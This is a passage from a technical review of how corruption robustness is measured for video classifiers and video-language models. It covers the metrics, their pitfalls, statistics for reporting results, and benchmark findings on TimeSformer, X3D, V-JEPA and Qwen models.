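The absolute score can make a bad result look acceptable because it cannot fall below $1 - A_{\text{clean}}/100$. A classifier with 40% clean accuracy scores at least 0.6, even if it gets every corrupted clip wrong. In the SSv2 tests by Schiappa and colleagues, SlowFast had an absolute robustness of 0.51 under noise and a relative robustness of 0.22. These scores imply that its accuracy fell from about 63% to about 14%.

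### When the less accurate classifier looks more robust

Suppose corruption lowers classifier A from 80% to 60% and classifier B from 50% to 40%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Corrupted accuracy (mPC) | 60% | 40% |
| Absolute robustness | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Relative accuracy (rPC) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Wrong on corrupted clips | 40% | 60% |

B is more robust by both scores, but A is the better choice for any mixture of clean and corrupted footage. B may score well because it recognizes only the easy clips to begin with, so it has few difficult ones to get wrong after corruption. A tester can check this by comparing the two classifiers only on clips that both classify correctly when clean.

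A network can have higher relative accuracy than another while being less accurate on both clean and corrupted clips. Yi and colleagues trained one network on clean clips from 40 Kinetics classes and another of the same design on foggy versions of those clips. The clean-trained network scored 78.9% on clean clips and 65.8% on corrupted ones, for a relative accuracy of 83.4%. The fog-trained network scored only 41.6% and 41.8%, but its relative accuracy was 100.5%. It was more accurate than the clean-trained network under fog (55.7% against 39.0%) but less accurate under each of the other eleven corruptions. Yi and colleagues also trained a network on each of those eleven corruptions. Of all thirteen networks, the two with the lowest accuracy on corrupted clips had the highest relative accuracy.

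Relative accuracy still helps explain a result by helping to separate gains under corruption from gains on all clips. Yi and colleagues use it this way and rank networks by mPC.

With few classes, guessing also inflates relative accuracy. Suppose a two-class alarm's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Its relative accuracy is 67%, but guessing would score 50%, so the alarm has lost 30 of the 40 points by which it beat guessing. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) makes this kind of correction for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It divides the drop in accuracy by the difference between the model's accuracy with and without the picture. For a video classifier, accuracy on blank clips could serve as the baseline.

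### Errors relative to a reference network

The mean corruption error (mCE) of Hendrycks and Dietterich compares a classifier's errors with those of a reference network. They chose AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With *E* for the error rate (100% minus accuracy), the corruption error for one type is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

and mCE is the average of $\text{CE}_c$ over all types. A value of 100% means as many errors as the reference, and lower is better. The division adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others.

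Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE is 100% minus mPC. But the choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts, which can change the ranking. Suppose classifier P has error rates of 10% under brightness changes and 60% under fog, while Q has 20% and 45%. Q makes fewer errors on average. If the baseline has error rates of 20% and 80%, P has the lower mCE, at 62.5% against 78.1%. If the baseline has 60% and 70%, Q has the lower mCE, at 48.8% against 51.2%.

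Readers can therefore interpret an mCE only if they know which reference model it uses. Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each of their two question sets as the reference for that set. The two reference models are different, and neither is AlexNet.

Relative mCE replaces the errors with the increase in errors:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \big(E_{c,s} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_s \big(E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s} - E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

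*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) shows how the two forms complement each other. An image network trained on ImageNet had an mCE of 66.6% but a relative mCE of 91.1%. It made a third fewer errors than AlexNet under corruption, mostly because it was more accurate overall. Pretraining the same architecture on about a billion Instagram images lowered its mCE to 51.7% and its relative mCE to 65.6%. This gain was largely specific to corruption, since clean accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 82.2%.

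The relative corruption error becomes erratic when a corruption barely affects the reference network. In the Kinetics tests by Yi and colleagues, changing the frame rate lowered the accuracy of 3D ResNet-18 by 1.1 points and that of X3D by 1.6 points. With 3D ResNet-18 as the reference, X3D's relative corruption error would be 145%, although the two losses differ by only half a point. Under fog, both networks lost 25.7 points, so it would be 100%.

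### How often the label flips

ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, tests whether a prediction stays the same as a picture changes slightly. Each of its sequences has more than 30 frames, which might show a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time. For *m* sequences of *n* frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring pairs of frames that receive different labels:

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

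The flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is its average over the types of change. In Orhan's tests, the mean flip rate was 46.1% for the network trained only on ImageNet and 27.8% for the largest of those pretrained on Instagram images.

For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each later frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame, because noisy frames have no natural order. The two methods can give very different flip rates. If a classifier changes its label at frame 16 of 31 and keeps the new one, comparing consecutive frames gives one flip in 30 comparisons, or 3%, while comparing with the first frame gives 16 in 30, or 53%.

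Neither version of the flip rate uses the true label, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has a flip rate of zero. The flip rate therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy. In a video stream, the action may change from one clip to the next. Comparing the prediction on each corrupted clip with the prediction on its clean original avoids counting those changes as instability.

### What an average can hide

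On the Kinetics subset, TimeSformer kept 83.0% of its clean accuracy under the six spatial corruptions and 90.9% under the six temporal ones, so a benchmark could report either figure by testing only one group. Near-duplicate corruptions also skew an average. H.265 compression appears twice among the twelve types, so it counts twice as much as fog.

One unusual result can account for most of the difference between two classifiers. On the SSv2 subset, TimeSformer averaged 49.7% accuracy under corruption, against 45.7% for TAM, a convolutional network. TAM scored only 19.2% under rain, and leaving rain out of the average reduces its deficit from 4.0 points to 1.4. TAM beat TimeSformer under six of the twelve corruptions, including packet loss, bit errors and both kinds of compression. The average would therefore mislead someone choosing a classifier for an indoor camera on a poor connection.

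Averaging accuracy over severities can hide a sudden failure. A classifier with accuracies of 78%, 77%, 75%, 40% and 10% at severities 1 to 5 has the same mean, 56%, as one with accuracies of 68%, 62%, 56%, 50% and 44%. The first classifier is more accurate up to severity 3 but close to useless at severity 5.

Corruption can also cause most of its loss of accuracy in a few classes. Suppose a classifier recognizes ten equally common actions with 80% accuracy each, and corruption lowers the average to 72%. Every class may have lost 8 points, or one class may have fallen to zero while the others stayed at 80%. If that class is "person falling", a care home that relies on the classifier to detect falls would miss all of them, and the average accuracy would not show this.

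Per-class accuracy alone can miss a shift toward a few labels, because a classifier that labels every unclear clip "walking" will score very well on walking. A confusion matrix counts how often the classifier gives each label to clips of each class, so it shows which classes the classifier gets wrong and which labels it gives them instead. In the matrices that Schiappa and colleagues computed for SSv2 under freezing and reversal, SlowFast and TimeSformer gave some labels to clips from many other classes, and the pattern differed noticeably between the two models.

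Besides the average loss, Saxena and colleagues report the largest drop in any condition and a severe-failure rate, the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Their figures for Molmo2-8B imply an average loss of about 2 points over 133 conditions on a general set of questions about pictures, but its largest loss was 33.9 points.

Published averages can also contain mistakes. Yi and colleagues report an mPC of 47.0% for S3D on the SSv2 subset, but its twelve scores average 45.3%. Schiappa and colleagues give SlowFast a mean relative robustness of 0.58 on SSv2-P, although its scores for the five corruption categories average 0.51.

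### Severity does not always track difficulty

Saxena and colleagues tested nine vision-language models in their main comparison, using 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity. On the general question set, mild glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average. The strongest JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. This is not very surprising, since severity levels have no common unit across corruptions.

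Stronger versions of the same corruption can do less harm. Glass blur lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at middle and 4.1 at high. Low severity also did more harm than high severity to the other three model families. Glass blur usually both displaces pixels and smooths the image. The smoothing grows with severity in these tests, and it may reduce the harm by hiding the jagged edges that the displacement creates.

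Saxena and colleagues also counted how often the loss shrank at any step up in severity. It did so in 30.2% of cases on the general questions and in 56.1% on a harder set that relies less on the pictures. These rates are hard to interpret because any reversal counts, however small, and the two sets have only 869 and 532 questions. If severity had no effect and the three losses were in random order, five of the six possible orders (83%) would count as reversals. They argue that fixed random seeds rule out sampling variance, but a fixed seed only makes one random draw repeatable. The glass blur result is more convincing than the overall rates because it is large and appears in every family.

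These models answer questions about still images, so the same corruptions may affect video classifiers differently. Even so, a tester should measure every severity that the camera produces, because a model that passes at severity 5 may still fail at severity 1.

### Gains that offset losses

A small change in accuracy can conceal many changed answers. If corruption breaks 10% of a classifier's predictions and repairs 9%, accuracy falls by only one point. Let *b* be the share of clips that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when corrupted, and *r* the share that it gets wrong when clean and right when corrupted. Then

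$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}} = b - r$$

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measured both shares with BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions about images. Across 13 models, 19 corruptions and five severities, 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong (*b*) and 4.8% from wrong to right (*r*). Accuracy therefore fell by 7.2 points, although 16.9% of answers changed in one direction or the other. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers are sensitive to corruption, so both shares would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

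They also report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making predictions less reliable. Such gains are exceptions, since each of the 13 models lost 4.0 to 11.5 points on average. Saxena and colleagues also found gains, but those on their general question set were only 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions out of 869. A small gain under mild corruption is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

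To detect changes that leave the answer intact, Sui and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to its options. One of their measures is the gap between confidence and correctness:

$$\big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - p_{\max}\,\big|$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen answer. If a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6 while accuracy stays the same. For answers that remained correct, the average increase was only 0.019, so most of the damage appeared in answers that became wrong. A video classifier also produces a score for each class, so a tester can compute the same gap from its probabilities.

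### Confidence intervals and repeated noise

Even a perfectly executed test uses a limited number of clips. For an accuracy *p* (as a fraction) on *n* independent clips, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,653 clips and an accuracy of 60%, the interval extends about 2.4 points either way, from 57.6% to 62.4%.

Corrupting each clip in 60 ways produces 99,180 corrupted clips, but they show only 1,653 scenes. Putting the larger number into the formula would give a margin of error of 0.3 points, which is far too small. It is better to compute, for each original clip, the share of its corrupted versions that the classifier gets right. The margin is then 1.96 times the standard deviation of these shares, divided by √1,653.

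Comparisons are more precise when they use the same clips. If accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, treating the clean and corrupted results as two separate samples gives a margin of 3.2 points for the drop. Pairing each corrupted clip with its clean original gives

$$(b - r) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + r - (b-r)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* = 12% and *r* = 2%, the margin is only 1.7 points. The same formula applies when comparing two classifiers on the same corrupted clips, with *b* as the share that only the first gets right and *r* as the share that only the second gets right. If the first leads by 2 points and exactly one of them is right on 5% of clips, the margin is 1.1 points and the lead is clear, but if exactly one is right on 20% of clips, the margin is 2.2 points and the lead could be chance.

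Random corruption adds a second source of chance variation, because a different draw of noise or a different lost packet may change the classifier's answer. If every clip receives its own draw, the intervals above already include this variation. Repeating the test with new seeds reduces it, but often not by much, and collecting more clips would help more. If a quarter of the variance at 60% accuracy comes from the draws, using five draws per clip instead of one narrows the margin of error from 2.4 points to 2.1.

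Repeating the test with different corruption matters more when all clips share the same corruption, such as a single smear on the lens or one fixed pattern of sensor noise. The confidence interval then applies only to that smear or pattern, however many clips the test includes. The tester should use several smears or patterns and report how much the accuracy varies among them. For the same reason, a claim about an architecture or a training method requires results from several separately trained networks.

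Clips cut from the same recording aren't independent. A bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole recordings at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many recordings as the original test. The tester recomputes the score for a thousand or more such samples and uses the range of the middle 95% of scores as a confidence interval. This also works for rPC and mCE, which have no simple formula for the interval. With 60 conditions, about three will appear significant at the 5% level by chance, so one surprising condition deserves a second test on new clips.

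### The minimum to report

A reader can judge a result, and recompute it for another mixture of corruptions, if the report gives:

- the clean accuracy and the accuracy for every corruption at every severity, with the number of clips and classes;
- the settings of each corruption, the order of the processing steps, and whether the random values change between frames;
- the frames and views that the classifier receives, and any corruptions in its training data;
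- the weights behind each average and, for mCE, the reference network and its errors;
- the worst condition, the accuracy of each class in it, and the labels that the classifier gives too often;
- the shares of clips that corruption breaks and repairs;
- a confidence interval for each main result, with the number of independent recordings, noise draws and trained networks.

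## What benchmark tests have found

The earliest broad evidence comes from image classifiers. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015) on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE), which is measured relative to AlexNet's, was 76.7%, meaning it made about a quarter fewer errors on these images. But it was also far more accurate on clean images, and corruption added about as many errors as it did for AlexNet, so ResNet-50 was not noticeably better at coping with corruption. Later in 2019, Orhan reported that a network pretrained on Instagram images was both more accurate and better at coping with corruption.

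Sui and colleagues (2025) and Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on images with different sets of corruptions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the mCE series. The better models in these tests lose little performance on average but can still fail badly in one condition, as Molmo2-8B did.

Tests on still images leave out lost packets and changed frame rates, so the evidence on those has to come from video.

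### Eight networks on Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C

Yi and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks and one transformer, TimeSformer, on clean clips from the Kinetics and SSv2 subsets. Each network received 32 frames from a single clip per video, so predictions from other clips could not offset errors on a damaged one. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Kinetics: clean | Corrupted | Relative | SSv2: clean | Corrupted | Relative |
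|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 82.2 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 82.2 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |
| I3D | 70.5 | 57.7 | 81.8 | 58.5 | 46.1 | 78.9 |
| S3D | 69.4 | 56.9 | 82.0 | 58.2 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 54.3 | 78.5 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 74.3 |
| TAM | 66.9 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 53.3 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 40.8 | 76.9 |
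| X3D | 62.6 | 48.6 | 77.6 | 49.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |

The corrupted accuracies for SSv2 in this table are the means of each network's twelve published scores. For six of the eight networks, Yi and colleagues print averages that are 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than these means. Because of this mistake, TAM ranks fifth under corruption by the printed averages instead of third.

TimeSformer leads on the Kinetics subset by every measure. On the SSv2 subset, TAM is the most accurate network on clean clips but trails TimeSformer under corruption. Its deficit comes from rain, motion blur (33.4% against TimeSformer's 45.1%) and changed frame rates (49.9% against 57.1%). On the other nine corruptions, TAM averages 49.5% and TimeSformer 49.1%.

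Averaging over the eight networks gives a picture of the corruptions themselves:

| Corruption | Points lost on Kinetics | Points lost on SSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 26.0 | 16.2 |
| Contrast | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| Shot noise | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Rain | 18.8 | 25.2 |
| Motion blur | 14.8 | 21.2 |
| Saturation | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Bit errors | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| H.265 with CRF | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Brightness | 7.5 | 6.3 |
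| Packet loss | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| H.265 with ABR | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Changed frame rate | 1.3 | 9.7 |

Fog, low contrast and shot noise do the most harm on Kinetics, while rain, motion blur and shot noise do the most on SSv2. Comparing datasets across a row is safer than comparing corruptions down a column, because both datasets went through the same simulation, whereas differences between corruptions partly reflect how strong each simulation is.

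Fog and contrast corruptions reduce accuracy much less on SSv2 than on Kinetics, even as a share of SSv2's lower clean accuracy. Both hide the scene, which networks trained on Kinetics depend on heavily. Compression also reduces accuracy less on SSv2. Packet loss lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points on both datasets, although it is one of the corruptions that spread from frame to frame.

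### Why motion blur and frame rate matter more on SSv2

A Kinetics classifier can often name the action in a blurred clip because the setting, such as a swimming pool, is still recognizable. An SSv2 classifier needs to know what the hand does to the object. In the coin clip, motion blur smears the coin along its path, and the smear in a single frame looks the same whichever way the coin moved. The classifier has to work out the direction by comparing frames, and the blur makes the coin's position in each frame less certain.

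Changing the frame rate leaves each frame intact but alters the movement between frames. A filter that has learned to respond to a coin moving 5 pixels per frame now receives a coin that moves 10, or one that stays still and then jumps. The seven convolutional networks lost 9.5 to 11.9 points on SSv2, while TimeSformer lost 3.4. The reason may be that a convolutional filter has a fixed reach of a few neighbouring frames, whereas TimeSformer's attention can compare each frame with all the others. Results from one transformer aren't enough to establish this.

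Clip length may also contribute. Yi and colleagues give 3 to 5 seconds for SSv2 videos and 6 to 10 for Kinetics. At 10 frames a second, a four-second video has 40 frames and a ten-second video has 100. Halving the rate leaves the four-second video with 20, fewer than the 32 the network takes, so some frames have to repeat. A tester whose camera drops frames should therefore count the different frames left in each clip before attributing errors to the network.

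Rain, whose streaks add movement to the clip, also caused larger losses on SSv2 for most networks. The losses ranged from 8.3 points for TimeSformer to 42.6 for TAM. X3D and SlowFast, the two weakest networks on clean SSv2 clips, lost only 12.9 and 14.7 points.

### Kinetics400-P and SSv2-P

Two years later, Schiappa and colleagues tested six networks on the full Kinetics-400 test set, with ten clips per video. Four were convolutional: R3D (a 3D ResNet), I3D, SlowFast and X3D. The other two, TimeSformer and MViT, were transformers. MViT progressively merges neighbouring patches, so it needs less computation. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that four of the six networks kept in each category of corruption.

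| Network | Noise | Blur | Frame order and timing | Compression | Camera motion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViT | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| R3D | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| X3D | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SlowFast | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

TimeSformer had a mean of 0.88. The transformers' advantage is largest under noise, where TimeSformer kept 0.84 and no convolutional network kept more than 0.62. The transformers have no such advantage when the frames are frozen, shuffled or reversed. Every network was robust to those changes on Kinetics, and R3D did slightly better than MViT.

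Surprisingly, rotating every frame of a video by the same angle harmed classifier performance more than rotating each frame by a different random angle. Schiappa and colleagues suggest that this is because random angles leave some frames close to upright. If so, a steady fault, such as a camera mounted at a tilt, can be worse than a severe but irregular one, because it leaves no frames close to upright.

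On SSv2, they tested four networks, three of which have a complete set of published scores:

| Network | Noise | Blur | Frame order and timing | Compression | Camera motion | Mean as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| X3D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| SlowFast | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The SSv2 scores reported by Schiappa and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that convolutional networks may suit a dataset where time matters more. They base the suggestion on transformers typically being less robust than X3D on SSv2. However, TimeSformer has the highest mean score, though only slightly, and SlowFast and I3D (0.64), which are also convolutional, are far behind. X3D is ahead under noise and compression, but TimeSformer is clearly ahead under changes to frame order and timing,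 which should favour convolutional networks if the suggestion were right.

X3D compares better with TimeSformer on accuracy than on relative scores. Combining the absolute and relative scores gives clean accuracies of roughly 60% for X3D and 55% for TimeSformer. Subtracting the published mean losses leaves about 45% for X3D and 42% for TimeSformer under corruption. X3D would therefore be the better choice for that mixture of corruptions, but this comparison does not show how convolutional networks perform in general.

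These scores call for some caution because all three published means are 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the average of the five categories. X3D's blur scores are also inconsistent with each other. An absolute score of 0.90 means a loss of 10 points. For a network with 60% clean accuracy, that gives a relative score of about 0.83, but the table lists 0.67.

TimeSformer's lead in frame order and timing is also hard to interpret, because this category includes reversal, which favors networks that are insensitive to direction. However, the study has evidence that TimeSformer is sensitive to direction. When clips of five SSv2 actions and their opposites were reversed, the classes stayed separate in plots of TimeSformer's internal features but overlapped in those of X3D and SlowFast.

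### Clean accuracy and pretraining as explanations

Both studies concluded that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. The transformers also differ in other ways; for example, they may be better classifiers.

On the Kinetics subset, clean accuracy explains much of TimeSformer's accuracy under corruption. Among the seven convolutional networks, corrupted accuracy rises almost linearly with clean accuracy. A straight line fitted to their results predicts 69.4% under corruption for a network with TimeSformer's clean accuracy of 82.2%. TimeSformer scores 71.4%, 2 points above the line, while TAM falls about 2 points below it. The prediction is rough because it extrapolates 9 points beyond the clean accuracy of the best convolutional network, but it leaves little of TimeSformer's result to attribute to its architecture.

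The explanation works less well for Kinetics400-P. SlowFast's scores imply a clean accuracy of about 77%, close to the 78.0% that Bertasius and colleagues reported for TimeSformer on the same dataset. Yet under noise, SlowFast kept only 53% of its accuracy, while TimeSformer kept 84%.

Pretraining is another possible explanation. TimeSformer usually starts from weights learned by classifying millions of photographs. Yi and colleagues don't state in their main text which of their networks, if any, were pretrained this way. Schiappa and colleagues tested the effect directly on two smaller datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51, by training networks both from scratch and from weights learned on Kinetics. Pretraining made the networks more robust overall and helped the transformers more.

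Pretraining on photographs can't fully explain the differences in robustness either. MViT was presented as a transformer that did not need large outside datasets, and it was the most robust of the six networks on Kinetics400-P.

Differences between datasets are perhaps the best evidence that architecture alone does not explain robustness. In tests by Yi and colleagues, TimeSformer kept 91% of its clean accuracy under shot noise on the Kinetics subset, more than any other network. On the SSv2 subset it kept 69%, less than I3D's 75%. The scores from Schiappa and colleagues follow the same pattern, with X3D ahead of TimeSformer under noise on SSv2. If attention itself protected a network from noise, changing the dataset should not remove the protection. The training videos and what the network learns from them seem to matter at least as much as the architecture.

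### The disagreement about model size

Yi and colleagues found that robustness grows with a model's size and the computation it uses. Schiappa and colleagues explicitly disagreed, arguing that more parameters do not necessarily make a model more robust. The two groups disagree partly because they defined robustness differently.

The clearest comparison of size is between 3D ResNet-18 and 3D ResNet-50, which share a design. On the Kinetics subset, the larger network was 6.8 points more accurate on clean clips and 5.9 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Its relative accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 80.5% for the smaller network. On SSv2, the differences were 4.4 and 3.3 points, and both networks had a relative accuracy of about 77%. The larger network is the better choice for corrupted footage, mostly because it is more accurate in general.

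The evidence that more computation makes video classifiers more robust comes largely from comparing networks that also differ in design. 3D ResNet-50 uses 180 billion arithmetic operations per clip, SlowFast 47 billion and X3D 18 billion. On the Kinetics subset, 3D ResNet-50 keeps the largest share of its accuracy under corruption and X3D the smallest, but on SSv2 X3D keeps a larger share than 3D ResNet-50.

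The two studies' results differ most for X3D, the smallest network in either, with 3.8 million parameters. On Kinetics400-P, X3D kept as much of its accuracy under corruption as R3D (32.5 million parameters) and more than SlowFast (34.6 million). MViT (36.6 million) also kept more than TimeSformer (122 million). But in the tests by Yi and colleagues, X3D was the least accurate network on Kinetics, more than 10 points behind 3D ResNet-50 even on clean clips. Its scores on Kinetics400-P imply a clean accuracy of about 76%, slightly above R3D's.

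Differences in training may explain this. Yi and colleagues trained every network themselves on half of Kinetics with nearly the same settings, which may not have suited X3D. Schiappa and colleagues used weights released with the official implementations. If X3D was poorly trained in the earlier study, its weak results are not evidence that small networks are fragile. A tester should compare trained models as they would run on the camera, and treat parameter count as only weak evidence of robustness.

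### Five encoders in 2026

Newer video models usually learn from unlabelled video first, and how they learn may affect their robustness. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* compares five encoders, networks that turn a clip into a set of numerical features. All five are transformers with about 300 million parameters. The study leaves each encoder unchanged and trains a small classifier on its features, using the same classifier design for all five.

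The encoders differ in what they learned to do. Three versions of V-JEPA, from Meta, learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 learned to fill in the hidden pixels. VideoPrism, from Google, learned to match videos with text and to predict hidden parts. The corruption test on EGTEA, the set of first-person kitchen videos, applied six corruptions from ImageNet-C at three severities:

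| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Relative accuracy, all six | Without elastic distortion | Accuracy under elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 97.2% | about 30% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 85.7% | 93.9% | about 33% |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 87.4% | 93.1% | about 38% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 81.0% | 90.2% | about 19% |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 66.3% | 70.4% | about 16% |

V-JEPA 2.1 loses about 2 points on average to motion blur, snow, pixelation, impulse noise and brightness changes, but almost 50 points to elastic distortion.

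The study explains the outlier partly by the fact that strong encoders start with higher accuracy and so can lose more. That can't explain why the newest V-JEPA model is less accurate than the oldest under elastic distortion, after starting 15 points ahead. Someone testing a camera can reasonably leave out elastic distortion, since no ordinary camera produces it, but leaving it out is less reasonable when claiming that V-JEPA 2.1 is robust to corruption in general.

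On SSv2, V-JEPA 2.1 again kept the largest share of its accuracy under five of the six corruptions. That test used only 500 videos, so small differences between encoders mean little.

None of the six corruptions imitates a transmission fault, but some of the study's other tests come closer. Freezing a continuous stretch of frames left V-JEPA 2.1 with 88.6% of its clean accuracy on EGTEA, VideoPrism with 84.0% and VideoMAEv2 with 81.7%. Even the best of these encoders lost more accuracy from frozen frames than from snow or noise, on average. V-JEPA 2.1 lost only 3% of its accuracy when a grey square moved across the picture.

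The models differed most when blocks of the video went black for several frames. At the strongest setting, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 61.1%, VideoMAEv2 8.8% and VideoPrism 4.2%. V-JEPA's training may partly explain its result, because it also involved video with missing parts, but so did VideoMAEv2's training. Real decoders usually fill gaps instead of leaving them black, so these figures don't transfer directly to packet loss.

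Comparing the two V-JEPA models also tests whether more training data improves robustness. V-JEPA 2 was trained on 22 million clips and V-JEPA 1 on about 2 million, with the same architecture and training task. The extra data raised clean accuracy on EGTEA by about 10 points, but relative accuracy, excluding elastic distortion, rose by less than one point. VideoPrism was trained on the largest collection and kept the smallest share of its clean accuracy. The amount of data therefore explains little of the difference in robustness. The training task may explain more, but the encoders also differ in resolution, clip length and the kind of video they were trained on, and the study does not claim that the task is the cause.

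Comparing an encoder's features before and after corruption requires no labelled clips, but it can be a misleading test of robustness. VideoPrism's features had a cosine similarity of 0.994 between clean and corrupted clips, where 1 means the same direction. That was the highest of the five encoders, yet VideoPrism lost the most accuracy. Its features may change so little because they don't separate the classes well even on clean clips.

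### Twenty-three video-language models

Video-language models answer questions about a video in words, so they can do a classifier's job without a fixed list of labels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models with publicly available weights in *GRAPE-Bench*, using 32,523 multiple-choice questions, each with a clean video and a corrupted copy. The corrupted driving videos have rain, snow, darkness or fog, and the corrupted daily-life videos have one of eight other corruptions.

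Every model lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points of accuracy over all twelve corruptions. Qwen3.6-27B lost the least, falling from 88.1% to 80.3%.

Glass occlusion appears to do the most harm in the daily-life videos. It covers parts of the image with soft, half-transparent patches, adds local blur and tints the image, much like a thumbprint on the lens. All 23 models were least accurate on these videos under glass occlusion. Their average accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 67.5% for defocus, 69.6% for low bit rate, 73.5% for motion blur and 76.4% for bit errors.

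The design limits what we can conclude from this ranking. Each set of three questions about a video has only one corruption, so the figures for glass occlusion and bit errors come from different questions. He and colleagues balanced the assignment of corruptions within each video source, so harder questions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 7 points or more. But each corruption has only one strength setting, and heavier bit errors or cleaner glass could reverse the order.

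On the driving videos, snow lowered accuracy by an average of 9.5 points, rain by 8.9 and darkness by 6.4. Accuracy fell most on the easiest question in each set, which is about a main object or event. Simulated snow lowered accuracy by 13.9 points on the easiest questions and 6.7 on the hardest. Part of the reason may be that models have more correct answers to lose on easy questions. Still, the easy questions are the closest to what a classifier does, so the overall average probably understates the loss for classification tasks.

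### Which older findings survive

The most consistent finding is that models with higher accuracy on clean videos also tend to have higher accuracy on corrupted ones. This holds for the 2021 networks, the five encoders on EGTEA and the 23 video-language models, whose ranking on corrupted videos closely follows their ranking on clean ones. Clean accuracy on similar footage is therefore a reasonable first guide for someone choosing between models without corrupted test clips, although TAM's results on SSv2 show that a single corruption can make it misleading.

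The newer results favour a qualified version of the claim about size. He and colleagues conclude that larger models do not consistently lose less, because the loss in points sometimes grows. In the Qwen3.5 family, it was 10.4 points for the model with 0.8 billion parameters and 11.3 for the one with 2 billion. But the larger model also had more to lose. Dividing corrupted by clean accuracy gives a steadier pattern:

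| Qwen3.5 model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 66.4% | 56.0% | 84.3% |
| 2 billion | 75.1% | 63.8% | 85.0% |
| 4 billion | 80.9% | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| 9 billion | 84.0% | 74.6% | 88.8% |
| 27 billion | 88.2% | 80.3% | 91.0% |

In the four other families with more than one size, each larger model also kept a larger share of its accuracy than the next smaller one. Correcting for lucky guesses would strengthen the pattern, since guessing inflates the scores of the weakest models most. Larger models therefore seem more robust within a family, as Yi and colleagues argued, although the gain from each step up in size is small. Size is a poor guide to robustness across families, as Schiappa and colleagues argued. For example, Cosmos-Reason2 with 32 billion parameters kept 87.8% of its accuracy, less than the Qwen3.5 model with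 9 billion.

The claim that transformers are more robust is now of little practical use, because robustness varies widely among transformers. The five encoders tested on EGTEA are all transformers of the same size, yet under elastic distortion they kept between 70% and 97% of their undistorted accuracy. TimeSformer, the most robust network of 2021, did worst in a further SSv2 test in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, where its accuracy fell faster with corruption severity than that of V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE, an earlier relative of VideoMAEv2.

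None of the newer tests repeats the comparison of frame rates on Kinetics and SSv2. The greater sensitivity on SSv2 is at least partly due to what its labels mean, so it probably applies to newer models too, though how strongly is unknown. TimeSformer lost 3.4 points where other networks lost about 10, which suggests that a model can avoid much of the loss.

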